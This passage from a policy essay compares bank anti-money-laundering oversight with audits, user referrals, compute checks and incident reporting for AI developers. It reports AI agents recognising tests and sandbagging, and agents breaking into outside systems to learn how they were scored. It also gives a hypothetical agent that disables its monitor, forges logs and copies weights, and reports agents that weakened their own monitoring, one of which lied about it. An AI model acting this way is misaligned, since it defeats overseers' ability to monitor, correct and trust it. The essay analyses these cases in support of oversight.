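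A first-level audit would probably have missed UBS's errors, because the auditor takes most of the firm's statements at face value. At the second level, whether the auditor found them would depend on the sample. Second-level auditors assume that the areas they sample are representative, and they do not expect to find systems that the developer has left out. But they see records of how the developer allocates its computing power, so they could compare those records with the developer's list of models. This would be a rough form of sampling from the source that does not require a third-level audit.

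Developers run many models, including research versions, versions for particular customers, and internal tools with broader permissions than the public product. Brundage and colleagues warn that an auditor may examine the best-behaved one and reach a conclusion that is true of that system but misleading about the company. Results also go out of date, sometimes within days, when a developer adds a tool or loosens a filter. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds, and that the finding expire when those conditions change. Without such conditions, an annual audit report could describe a system that no longer exists when people read it.

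Whether an audit finds violations also depends on what the developer promised. Homewood and colleagues separate a compliance review, which asks whether a company follows its framework, from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework would keep the risk acceptable. The Illinois audit is mostly a compliance review. Some commitments are too vague to violate, such as Anthropic's statement that it "may also solicit external expert input" before certain decisions. Homewood and colleagues suggest translating a framework into a list of specific controls and checking each one. For example, to check the two-person rule for copying model weights, the auditor could compare the approvals with the storage system's own record of copies.

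Big accounting firms know how to run compliance reviews and protect secrets but know little about frontier AI, while specialist evaluators have the opposite strengths. Pairing the two makes sense, but an accounting firm's reputation doesn't guarantee its independence. The consulting arms of Deloitte and PwC, two of the four largest firms, produced the altered reports in New York. A small evaluator may also struggle to stay independent, because it may have only a few possible clients and depend on their goodwill for access to unreleased models, even if it charges no fee.

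Employees may also withhold information from auditors. Homewood and colleagues list reasons that include fear of retaliation, loyalty to colleagues who all gain from a release, and worry about breaking confidentiality agreements. Auditors can offer private interviews, but in a team of eight a manager may guess who talked. The Illinois auditor must describe its methods, and readers can check that description for how many people it interviewed and whether managers chose them.

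### Models that recognise a test

A bank's monitoring software processes a test payment like any other, although the bank's staff may tidy their files before an examiner arrives. An AI model might behave better during a test because it can pick up clues that the situation is artificial, such as an invented company name, a temptation that is too convenient, or a task that resembles a published test.

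The second International AI Safety Report, which a large international panel of experts published in February 2026, concluded that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and warned that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before release. A model may have learned from its training data that certain situations are tests that call for careful answers, and the evidence does not show that models routinely plan to deceive their testers. Either way, the auditor's results no longer describe ordinary use. Some models also try to find out how they are being tested. METR's August 2026 investigation of an incident at OpenAI found that agents had broken into another company's systems, apparently mainly to learn how their evaluation was scored.

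The closest precedent for a model that behaves better when it is being tested is probably Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected official emissions tests and made its diesel cars run more cleanly during them. Regulators could look for the engineers and the code. But a model can learn this behavior in training without anyone intending it, so there may be no guilty employee or line of code to find.

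Suppose a model breaks a safety rule in 2 percent of real tasks, but recognises 80 percent of tests and follows the rule whenever it does. An auditor who runs 500 tests would find about 2 violations on average instead of 10, and report a rate of 0.4 percent. Running 5,000 tests would not change the expected rate, but would make the auditor more confident in a number that is five times too low. As at UBS, the tests come from the wrong population, so a larger sample does not help.

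As in the UBS case, part of the answer is to start from real activity. An auditor can read a random sample of records from ordinary use and compare how the model behaves there and in staged tests. A large difference is a warning sign even if the staged results are good. Auditors can also build tests from real tasks and insert them unannounced into a model's normal work. Brundage and colleagues would have second-level auditors use access to the model's inner workings to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. An auditor with only outside access has to rely on what the model does and writes, and a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

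These methods work least well for the rarest and worst events. In ordinary use, a model rarely has the chance to help with a biological weapon or steal model weights, so auditors have to stage such situations, and the staged situations are likely to look like tests. For these events, controls that work whether or not the model detects a test, such as limits on what it can access, deserve more trust than good behaviour in tests.

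### Questions to ask of an audit report

Someone reading an audit report on a bank or an AI developer can learn a lot from what it covers and how the auditor worked. These questions apply to both, except the last, which is only for AI:

- Who chose the auditor, who paid, and what other work has the auditor done for the firm in the past few years?
- Who could see the drafts, and did the firm ask for changes? Corrections of fact are normal, but a recommendation that disappears needs an explanation.
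- Did the auditor draw samples from source records or from inside the system under test? If the report does not specify, assume the second.
- How large was each sample, and how large a gap could it have missed? No faults in 60 records still leaves room for a gap of 3 or 4 percent.
- Did the auditor watch the control catch something, or only confirm that it existed?
- Which systems did the auditor leave out, and who decided that?
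- Did the auditor ask only whether the firm keeps its promises, or also whether those promises are strong enough?
- What has changed since the auditor finished, and which findings depended on it?
- Could the model have recognised the tests, and how did its behaviour in them compare with its behaviour in real use?

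## Reporting suspicious users

When a bank's monitoring, escalation and testing all work, the bank files suspicious activity reports (SARs). Each one is an accusation against a customer, and the law forbids the bank to tell the customer about it, so the customer cannot correct a mistake. AI companies have begun to make similar accusations against their users. This is where they most resemble banks, and they are likely to report too much, as banks do.

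### How many reports, and how many help

According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026), financial firms filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports (SARs) in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier. That is about 13,000 a day. They also filed 21.5 million routine reports of large cash transactions. The ten biggest filers accounted for about 45 percent of the previous year's SARs, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), so a few large banks can move the national total by changing their filing habits.

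FinCEN doesn't publish the share of SARs that helped an investigator. The nearest official figure is the FBI's count of SARs from the 2025 financial year that named people it was investigating. Five FBI programmes, ranging from financial crime to terrorism, had about 20,100 such reports, or one in every 240 filed. The count excludes other agencies, and a report may become useful years after a bank files it. But some of the counted SARs may have given the FBI no new information.

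Other estimates are higher. In 2018 the Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large banks and wants lighter rules, surveyed 19 institutions that had filed more than 640,000 SARs the year before. At the median institution, law enforcement followed up on 4 percent of them. This figure may understate how many reports were used, because investigators can use a report without contacting the bank. In 2017 Europol estimated that European authorities further investigated about 10 percent of the suspicious transaction reports they collected, but national authorities differ in what they count as a report and as an investigation.

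People who use the database rate it much more highly. Of about 1,400 users who answered FinCEN's 2025 survey, 91 percent found the data valuable for detecting or deterring crime, and 86 percent said it had helped them open a new investigation or examination. FinCEN warns that the response rate was below 80 percent and that it has not checked whether nonrespondents hold different views. It also asked users whether the database helps, not how many of its reports do.

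Both sets of figures can be right because of how investigators work. In the 2025 financial year, the IRS's criminal investigators searched the bank data in 94 percent of their cases, but only 11.7 percent of the cases they opened began with a bank's report of any kind. So most of the time, an investigator already has a name and looks it up. The SAR database can be useful for these searches even if nobody reads millions of the reports in it, but a constant stream of reports is a poor way to alert investigators to new suspects, because people soon start ignoring the alerts.

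### Why most reports are false

Even a careful bank will mostly report innocent customers if laundering is rare among the payments it examines. In an invented example, a bank's software raises 100,000 alerts in a year, and 1 percent involve laundering. The bank's investigators judge 95 percent of alerts correctly, whether the customer is guilty or innocent.

| Illustrative numbers | Laundering | Innocent | Total |
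|---|---|---|---|
| Investigators file a report | 950 | 4,950 | 5,900 |
| Investigators close the alert | 50 | 94,050 | 94,100 |
| Total | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 |

Although the investigators are right 19 times out of 20, 84 percent of their reports concern innocent people. The reports are still useful. If the police have time for 3,000 cases and choose them from the 5,900 reports, they will find about 480 launderers. If the bank reported all 100,000 alerts, the police would find about 30 in the same number of cases.

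### Takáts's model of crying wolf

The economist Előd Takáts set out to explain why a bank might report nearly everything. Takáts (2006), in *A Theory of “Crying Wolf”*, models a single payment in five steps:

1. The payment is either legal or laundering, and laundering is the less likely of the two.
2. The bank decides whether to pay for a check, which gives a warning or an all-clear and is sometimes wrong.
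3. If it has checked, the bank decides whether to file a report, at a small cost.
4. The government sees only whether the bank filed. It can't see how suspicious the bank was. It then decides how hard to investigate.
5. If the government proves laundering that the bank did not report, it fines the bank. A bank that reports an innocent customer pays nothing.

A bank that has checked a payment will report it if the expected fine for staying silent is higher than the cost of filing:

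probability of laundering × chance that the government uncovers it × fine > cost of a report

In the invented example, an alert that investigators have cleared still has a 1 in 1,882 chance of being laundering. Suppose a report costs $100 and the government uncovers 1 in 500 unreported cases. The bank will then report cleared alerts once the fine for a missed case passes about $94 million. It will report a doubtful alert, with a 1 percent chance of being laundering, once the fine passes $5 million. Doubtful cases therefore begin to fill the queue at fines far below the level at which the bank reports everything.

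If the fine is very low, the bank saves money by not checking, and the government learns nothing. If the fine is moderate, the bank checks and reports only the warnings. If the fine is too high, the bank reports every payment, and the government must again choose cases blindly. Prosecutions fall to the level they would have reached with no reports. Society is worse off than with no fines, because banks still pay for all the checks and paperwork. This is an extreme form of defensive filing, in which a firm reports doubtful cases to avoid blame.

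Takáts proposes lower fines or a fee for each report. The government could return the fees to the industry as a whole so that banks would not lose money on average. The model also implies that fines should fall as laundering becomes more harmful, because the government then investigates more. A bank that fails to report is then more likely to be caught, so a smaller fine is enough to deter it. On this view, the Patriot Act's higher fines were a natural reaction to the attacks of September 2001 but may have been a mistake.

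These results depend on the assumption that the government learns only whether a report exists. A real SAR includes a written account of the facts, and investigators can search millions of SARs by name, so extra reports do less damage than in the model. Takáts also treats banks as honest informants. That assumption fits a bank afraid of its examiners better than it fits TD, which filed too few reports because it would not pay for monitoring.

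Takáts offers suggestive evidence. FinCEN's fines for failure to file rose from $0.1 million in 2002 to $35 million in 2004. The number of SARs banks filed each year grew by about 20,000 a year in the late 1990s and by about 45,000 a year from 2001. Money laundering prosecutions peaked in 1999 and then declined. But American investigators changed their priorities after September 2001, and a few years of national totals aren't enough to separate the effect of that change from the effect of fines.

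An Italian study with better data, *The impact of anti money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2019), found less cause for alarm. It compared changes in reporting at banks that inspectors had visited with changes at other banks. The inspected banks then filed more reports, especially when the authorities took further action, and the increase was not limited to low-quality reports. An inspection is milder than a billion-dollar penalty, so the finding is compatible with the model, in which some pressure improves reporting and too much makes it worse.

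Some American reports rest on thin grounds. In August 2026 FinCEN published an analysis of reports that might relate to human smuggling. Money services businesses, such as companies that send cash abroad, filed about 97 percent of them. In 59 percent of these businesses' reports, one reason for filing was that the sender and recipient had no verifiable family connection, although people often send money to friends and landlords.

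### Dropping whole groups of customers

In Takáts's model, the bank must accept every payment, but a real bank can refuse the customer. The Financial Action Task Force describes de-risking as ending or restricting business with whole categories of clients to avoid risk instead of managing it. A money transfer company might bring a bank $20,000 a year in fees. If monitoring the account takes $30,000 of staff time, and a single failure could cost the bank millions, the bank will probably close the account even if the company has done nothing wrong.

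Account closures can harm people whom the bank doesn't consider when it makes the decision. In 2014 the OCC ordered Merchants Bank of California, which handled most transfers from the United States to Somalia, to improve its anti-money-laundering controls. In February 2015 the bank closed the accounts of the companies that sent those transfers. Somali families relied on the money for food and school fees, and few other banks were willing to handle it. Some of the money probably moved into informal channels, which are harder for the police to monitor.

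Laundering rules are only part of the reason banks drop customers. The US Treasury's *De-risking Strategy* (2023) found that money transmitters, charities that work abroad and small foreign banks are affected most, and that banks drop them mainly because their accounts earn too little. Compliance costs lower those earnings, so the two explanations overlap. Takáts's fee on reports could make the problem worse by adding to the cost of every customer who looks unusual.

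### What AI companies report

Like banks, AI companies use software to find suspicious behaviour and people to judge it. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how this works for ChatGPT. Automated systems flag conversations, trained staff read them in context, and a smaller number of conversations get a deeper investigation with structured criteria. OpenAI alerts the police if it concludes that a user poses an "imminent and credible" danger to other people.

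American law requires online services to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit clearing house, although they don't have to search for it. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 such reports for the first half of 2026. No comparable duty covers threats of violence. American law on stored communications lets a company disclose a user's data in an emergency but sets no specific safety standard, as the Chinese technology site Huxiu's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026) explains, so each company sets its own.

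OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement from July to September 2026 (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). Earlier in the year, it was reporting child abuse material at about 300 times that rate. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots, but it has not published how many led to an arrest, which countries they went to or how many conversations it scanned. It has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to including any of this information.

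A few individual cases are public:

- **Florida, OpenAI.** A former Goldman Sachs analyst told ChatGPT about plans to kill an ex-girlfriend. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the logs to the county sheriff, and detectives compared them with messages the man had sent her. He pleaded guilty and received eight years' probation, Huxiu reports.
- **Florida, Anthropic.** A woman faces a felony charge after describing violent ideas to Claude, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Anthropic Reports User to the Police*.
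- **Brazil, OpenAI.** Police arrested a farmer whom they accused of discussing plans to kill his son. Rijo writes that he spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over what he typed but not ChatGPT's replies.

The first case is the strongest, because the police had evidence besides the chats. All three became public because they led to an arrest or a charge, so we can't tell from them how often referrals are mistaken.

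### The account OpenAI did not report

In June 2025 OpenAI's systems flagged the account of a teenager in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. About a dozen employees debated what to do, and some took the teenager's posts as a sign of real violence, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised by Hong Kong's *The Standard*. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had found no credible or imminent plan, as The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *ChatGPT maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect* (2026) reports. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) confirms that OpenAI banned the account without referring it to the police.

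On February 10, 2026, the user, by then 18, killed eight people at home and at a local school, then died by suicide. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police after the attack. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised to the town for not alerting the police. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient" (DW, 2026).

In hindsight, the decision not to refer the account to the police looks plainly wrong. But OpenAI's reviewers had presumably read many similar conversations by people who went on to hurt nobody. No outsider knows how many, so none can say how many false referrals OpenAI would have had to make to include this one. Banning the account without reporting it was a poor compromise, because OpenAI could no longer monitor it and the police never learned of it.

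The company has since lowered its threshold. By late February it said that, under changes it had already made, it would have sent the messages to the police (Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy's *OpenAI says recent policy changes would have flagged Tumbler Ridge shooter’s messages* (2026)). Under the policy it described in April, a user need not mention a target, a method and a time to be reported. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* points to a wave of lawsuits over the failure to report.

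AI companies now face almost exactly the incentives in Takáts's model, although no legislature designed them. Failing to report a dangerous user can lead to lawsuits and a public apology, while reporting a harmless one does the company little harm. Real cases are also far rarer than in banking. If one user in a million is planning an attack, and reviewers wrongly refer only one harmless user in 10,000, the police will receive about 100 false referrals for every real one. OpenAI's 200 referrals in three months suggest that it isn't overwhelming the police yet, but its incentives favor reporting more users.

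A mistaken referral to the police also does more harm than a mistaken SAR, which usually sits unread in a database. The police may answer a warning of imminent violence by sending armed officers to someone's home. If such warnings are usually wrong, officers may start to treat them as routine and respond slowly to a real one.

AI developers have a milder equivalent of de-risking. In autumn 2026 OpenAI announced that ChatGPT would be able to end chats in which someone seems fixated on violence, and that the company might pause a user's account if this happens repeatedly (Reuters, *OpenAI To Limit Weapons Information For Teens on ChatGPT in Violence-Prevention Push*, 2026). Users whom OpenAI believes to be under 18 will get less practical information about weapons even if they show no violent intent. A 16-year-old who hunts with a parent will lose some useful answers, but that is a small loss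 compared with a closed bank account, and a child's age is a better reason for caution than a customer's nationality. The companies should still publish how often their software gets a user's age wrong.

### No central office, and more private data

FinCEN collects every SAR in a standard form, and 464 agencies can search them. The Patriot Act also lets banks share suspicions with one another, and more than 65,000 SARs in the 2025 financial year mentioned such sharing. AI companies have nothing similar for violent threats. They may warn the FBI, a local force or a foreign police service, and each recipient has to judge the warning without knowing how reliable the company's earlier ones were. If a user makes half of a plan with one chatbot and half with another, nobody is in a position to connect the two.

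A central office could fix some of this, and the clearing house for reports of child abuse material shows that one can work. But copying FinCEN's database would be a mistake. Extra SARs do limited harm partly because investigators can store and search them, and because a payment record mostly shows what a person did with money. A chat log may contain fiction, a fantasy or a confession that the user would make to no one else. A searchable archive of millions of chat logs, nearly all from people who were never going to hurt anyone, would invade privacy far more than a database of payment records does.

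Reporting may also make it harder to help potentially violent users. If they expect a chatbot to call the police, they may stop talking about violent thoughts, and the chatbot can no longer steer them towards help. Huxiu compares the problem with *Tarasoff*, the 1976 case in which California's supreme court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect people whom their patients threaten. No study has established how often chatbot users hold back for this reason.

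Canada has argued most openly about whether to require reports. After the shooting, Geist opposed using a revived online harms bill to do so in *Why the Online Harms Act is the Wrong Way to Regulate AI* (2026). A policy brief from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy warned that a duty to report flagged chats would make companies monitor and disclose private conversations on a large scale, and would rely on a last resort when better design could prevent harm earlier. The government's Bill C-34, introduced in June 2026, would require chatbot companies to have protocols for crises involving self-harm or violence (paNOW, *Ottawa moves to bar kids under 16 from social media, regulate chatbots*, 2026). It has no duty to tell the police, which British Columbia had requested (Fraser Valley Today, *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says*, 2026).

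The Canadian government was probably right to leave the duty out for now. Lawsuits already give companies an incentive to report, and a legal penalty for missed reports would strengthen it. A better first step would be a small office that receives voluntary referrals, tells each company what came of its referrals, and deletes the unfounded ones after a fixed period. After a year or two it could publish the share of referrals that proved serious, which would give a legislature some basis for setting a threshold.

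### Customer checks for computing providers

Some AI risks come from people who build their own models instead of using a chatbot that a company monitors. These people need a great deal of computing power, which many of them rent. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that the US government require the companies that rent it out to identify their largest customers, keep records, and report high-risk customers. "Know your customer" is the banking term for customer checks. The government would set the threshold, build an office able to run the scheme, and seek matching rules abroad.

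False alarms are a much smaller problem here than in chats, because so few customers rent enough computing power to train a frontier model that an official could look at each of them. Providers already measure what they sell to bill for it, and they could report the quantity without reading the customer's data. Egan and Heim also want the threshold to change with the technology. A fixed threshold has caused problems in banking, where inflation has pushed more and more ordinary deposits over the unchanged $10,000 limit for cash reports.

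In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a related rule that would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those training large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department had not finalized the rule when President Trump revoked the executive order behind its AI provisions in January 2025. The rule would have covered only foreign customers, although a dangerous customer could just as well be a domestic company.

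A customer can try to avoid the threshold by splitting a training run among several providers, as launderers split cash into deposits of $9,500. A run of 10^26 operations would keep roughly 32,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, a type common in 2024, busy for three months at 40 percent of their top speed. If the run were split evenly among four providers, each would see a customer using only 8,000 chips. This is harder than splitting deposits because dividing a run between distant data centres is slow and difficult, but better methods are likely to make it easier. No single provider could see the whole run, so the government would have to collect records from all of them and add up each customer's total.

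## Reporting the firm's own failures

Unlike a bank that reports a customer, a firm that reports its own failure gives the government evidence against itself. The BSA mostly doesn't require banks to do this. A bank must report an employee it suspects of a crime, but it has no general duty to tell FinCEN that its monitoring has stopped working, so regulators usually find out by examining the bank and asking questions. The AI laws go further by requiring developers to report certain incidents unprompted. That is harder than answering an examiner honestly, which some banks have failed to do.

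### The reports Rabobank withheld

The American subsidiary of the Dutch bank Rabobank had at least 100 branches in California, several close to the Mexican border. In the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2018), it admitted that it had taken large cash deposits from Mexico that its staff knew were probably tied to drug trafficking. To get through their alerts, managers told staff not to further review transactions by customers on a "Verified List", even if a customer's behaviour changed. The list grew from fewer than ten customers in 2009 to more than 1,000 in 2012. The bank reported at least $368.7 million in suspicious transactions to FinCEN late or not at all.

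The OCC began its annual examination in November 2012, and the next month the bank hired a consultant to assess its anti-money-laundering programme. By early February 2013 the consultant had told the bank's executives and board that the programme had too few staff, that many were poorly qualified, and that they could not recognise the most serious laundering threats. A few days later the OCC sent draft findings and said it was considering a cease-and-desist order, which would have endangered the bank's pending merger with another Rabobank subsidiary.

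The executive in charge of the programme had already described its problems to the examiners. In late February a more senior colleague, who had written that he did not want to "risk others contradicting our findings", barred the executive from the next meeting with the OCC. He then put the executive on leave. On March 21 an examiner asked for the consultant's report. The bank replied the next day that the consultant had not completed an assessment. When the examiner asked again, the bank sent a harmless proposal by the same consultant. It handed over the real reports on April 18, with a cover letter that misstated who had seen them.

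The examiners knew what to ask for because the sidelined executive had mentioned the assessment at a meeting. Without that remark, they might have accepted the bank's first answer.

In February 2018 the subsidiary pleaded guilty to conspiring to obstruct the examination. It forfeited the $368.7 million, and a judge sentenced it to two years' probation and the maximum fine of $500,000, according to the Department of Justice's *Rabobank NA Sentenced for Conspiring to Impair, Impede, and Obstruct Its Primary Regulator*. The forfeiture was for the suspicious money, so the punishment for deceiving the examiners was the fine, probation and a criminal record.

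### The reviews Canaccord invented

In March 2026 FinCEN imposed an $80 million penalty on Canaccord Genuity, the American brokerage of a Canadian financial group. The firm was one of the largest traders of penny stocks, very cheap shares whose prices fraudsters often manipulate. FINRA had criticised its monitoring in 2013 and 2016, and each time the firm promised in writing to improve it. Yet until late 2021 only four employees, all with other duties, reviewed more than 100 different surveillance reports. Some kinds of report went unread for up to four years.

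In late 2020 FINRA asked Canaccord for evidence that staff were reviewing the reports. One employee falsified nearly 400 documents to show reviews that never happened. A second falsified other review records and backdated some of the firm's policies. Canaccord admitted these facts and dismissed both employees. Noste, Rosenbaum and Schonberger (2026), lawyers at Holland & Knight, describe the case as the alleged backdating of nearly 400 documents, which combines the first employee's falsified documents with the second's backdated policies.

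At Rabobank, senior executives misled the regulator to protect a merger. FinCEN attributes the falsification at Canaccord to two compliance employees, who may just have been hiding work they had not done. Their managers made this easy by never asking why reports that were supposedly reviewed regularly had not produced one warning in several years. An AI developer could have the same problem if it asked a small team to read thousands of flagged agent records and never checked that they had. UBS's silence about its delayed repairs was less brazen, but in all three cases the regulator had to discover the problem itself.

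### What a firm gains by coming forward

FinCEN weighs ten factors when it decides on a penalty, including whether the firm disclosed the violation promptly and voluntarily. The Canaccord order records that the firm did not, but doesn't specify how much this added to the penalty. Other agencies are more specific about the benefit of disclosure. In the most serious sanctions cases, the Treasury's sanctions office starts its calculation from the legal maximum, or from half of it if the firm disclosed the breach itself. Since May 2025, the Justice Department's Criminal Division has promised not to prosecute a company that promptly reports its own crime, cooperates fully and repairs the damage, if there are no aggravating circumstances.

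The Rabobank plea shows that a discount for self-reporting can be worth nothing. Under the federal sentencing guidelines, a court multiplies a base fine, here $500,000, by a range that depends on the company's culpability score. Rabobank's score was 10 before the parties took off two points for cooperating and accepting responsibility. The resulting score of 8 gave a range of $800,000 to $1.6 million. A company that reports its offence before an investigation is imminent, and then cooperates, gets five points off instead of two, which would have lowered the range to $500,000 to $1 million. But the parties treated $500,000 as the most the law allowed, so the fine would have been the same if Rabobank had reported itself. The prosecutors' promises to bring no further charges and not to ask for an outside monitor were probably worth far more to the bank.

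There is little direct evidence on whether such credit persuades banks to come forward. Better evidence comes from pollution control, where the US Environmental Protection Agency reduces penalties for companies that find, disclose and correct their own violations. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that facilities were more likely to disclose violations if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed. The study could not randomly assign enforcement, but its result makes sense because a discount is most attractive to a firm that expects to be caught. Similarly, the tax amnesty for secret offshore accounts was appealing mostly because Swiss banks had begun to give the American government their customers' names.

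The state AI laws offer no such credit. SB 53 bases the penalty on the severity of the violation. New York's office must consider passing incident reports to the attorney general, who brings the penalty cases. Neither state's law bars using a report as evidence against the developer that filed it. The European Commission has said that reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing, but act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* leaves open whether that will hold in practice.

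### One incident under three laws

The state laws define four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require actual harm, so the theft of a model's weights counts only if someone dies or is injured as a result. The fourth, a model deceiving its developer, covers near misses, but only if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

The European definition is wider in some respects. The AI Act defines a serious incident as one that leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of duties that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The voluntary code of practice adds serious cybersecurity breaches, including the theft of model weights, even if no one is hurt.

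The Act requires a report "without undue delay". The code sets deadlines of 2 to 15 days, depending on severity, and requires updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of the incident's resolution, as the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes. The 2-to-15-day period starts when the developer becomes aware that its model was involved. According to ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), a model need only be "reasonably suspected" of causing the disruption.

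Under the California Legislature's text, a developer has 15 days to report an incident after "discovering" it. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422* (2026) allows 72 hours from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has. Both states require a developer to warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

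Consider a hypothetical incident at a developer that all three regimes cover:

- **March 1, 2027.** An AI agent working on the company's internal software switches off the program that monitors it, writes false log entries to hide this, and copies part of a model's weights to a rented server outside the company.
- **March 3.** An automated check raises an alert about the log.
- **March 4.** An engineer reads the alert, takes it for a software fault and closes it.
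- **March 10.** The security team, looking into unusual network traffic, finds the copied weights and the false entries.
- **March 24.** A review committee decides that the event is a critical safety incident.

The table gives the latest date for a first report. The last row applies the bank rule for suspicious activity reports, for comparison.

| Rule | Time allowed | If the clock starts on March 10 | If it starts on March 24 |
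|---|---|---|---|
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | March 13 | March 27 |
| EU code, serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days | March 15 | March 29 |
| California SB 53 | 15 days | March 25 | April 8 |
| Bank suspicious activity report | 30 days | April 9 | April 23 |

In New York, the deadline should run from March 10. By then the security team had facts that would make most people believe an incident had occurred, and the second trigger would be pointless if a developer could always wait for its own determination. The answer in California is less clear. A developer could argue that it did not discover a "critical safety incident" until the committee decided that the event was one. A strict regulator could reply that the developer discovered it on March 10, or even on March 4, when an employee first read the alert. Counting from March 24 instead of March 10 would delay the deadline by two weeks,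 nearly as long as the whole 15-day period.

New York's deadline is a fifth as long as California's, but the difference in what triggers each deadline may matter more.

### When nobody classifies the event

Now suppose the committee instead concludes on March 24 that nobody opened the files on the rented server, that the copied part of the weights was useless alone, and that the agent's behaviour therefore did not materially increase the risk of a catastrophe. The theft itself does not qualify, because nobody died or was injured. The developer files nothing in either state, and no official learns that the committee had a decision to make. The committee might be right, but its members work for the company that would have to make the report, and the law gives no method for measuring a material increase in the risk of something that has never happened.

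SB 53 has a broader test for which employees it protects as whistleblowers than for what developers must report. Under the whistleblower test, the theft of model weights also counts if it causes damage to property or its loss. The drafters could therefore have written the reporting test more broadly.

The 30-day SAR deadline is longer than any of the AI deadlines, but it is harder for a firm to avoid triggering. The period runs from when the bank first detects facts that "may constitute a basis" for a report. A software alert does not start it automatically, so a bank has some time to investigate. The "reason to suspect" test also applied to Canaccord's unread surveillance reports. The firm's lookback has so far identified at least 160 SARs that it should have filed, and FinCEN penalised it for the failure to file even though hardly anyone had looked at the evidence.

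New York's wording comes close to this, but it still requires someone at the developer to learn the facts. If the alert of March 3 had stayed in a queue that nobody read, the developer could say it had learned nothing, and New York's reporting period would not have begun. A legislature could close the gap by copying the bank's test and treating a developer as knowing what a reasonably careful reader would have learned from its logs. That would be harsh on a company with billions of log entries, so a fairer rule might apply only to alerts that the developer's own framework describes as serious.

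The report forms have a simpler flaw. Both states ask for the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short plain description, and whether it involved internal use of a model. Neither asks when the developer discovered the incident, so an official can't tell from the form whether the report was on time.

### OpenAI's disclosures in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI let outsiders investigate, and Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on its premises for a total of six days. Two of them work for METR, and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published on August 26, covers how about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another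 came to cooperate. They write that OpenAI made no redactions important to their conclusions other than those noted in the report.

OpenAI limited the investigation to events from July 7 to 13, according to Greenblatt (2026). "AI #195" (November 2026), by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a later OpenAI account of agents running unauthorised commands on the company's own research computers on July 19, six days after that period ended. In Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one investigator recalls that the team started work a week before an OpenAI conference talk revealed important facts about the attack. So OpenAI controlled what the public learned and when, even while outsiders were investigating.

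Other disclosures came later. In June an OpenAI agent breached a portal holding data from Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable" (Information Age, November 2026, "Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach"). By October 16 OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June (Fortune, October 2026, "OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents"). Four days later it described two more, in which agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring. One of those agents falsely denied doing so (ABC News, October 2026, "OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring").

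The state laws probably would not have required a report on the Medicare breach, because no one seems to have been hurt and the agent targeted a government's system, not its developer's controls. The European code, which OpenAI has signed, has a category that might cover the breach, but that report would have gone to Brussels instead of Canberra. None of the regimes requires a developer to notify the victim when its agent breaks into a system, so Australia had to rely on OpenAI choosing to tell it or on general data protection rules.

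The agents that weakened OpenAI's monitoring come much closer to California's definition, especially the one that lied about it. Whether OpenAI had to report them depends on whether they increased catastrophic risk enough. The company said the behaviour might be "benign" over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. A developer that cannot explain an event cannot easily rule out the risk. Reports to the state are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI filed one. California's first annual summary is due on January 1, 2027, but it will contain only anonymised, aggregated information.

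### How much the published cases prove

OpenAI's defenders can fairly say it has done better than the banks. Rabobank's executives hid a consultant's report from an examiner who had asked for it three times. OpenAI published embarrassing cases that few outsiders would otherwise have heard of, and it let in outside investigators within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute had found no public information on how OpenAI would report serious incidents. OpenAI's openness has also brought it legal trouble. California has sued it over the attack, and the European Commission reportedly plans a formal investigation. If candour brings only lawsuits, other developers may publish less.

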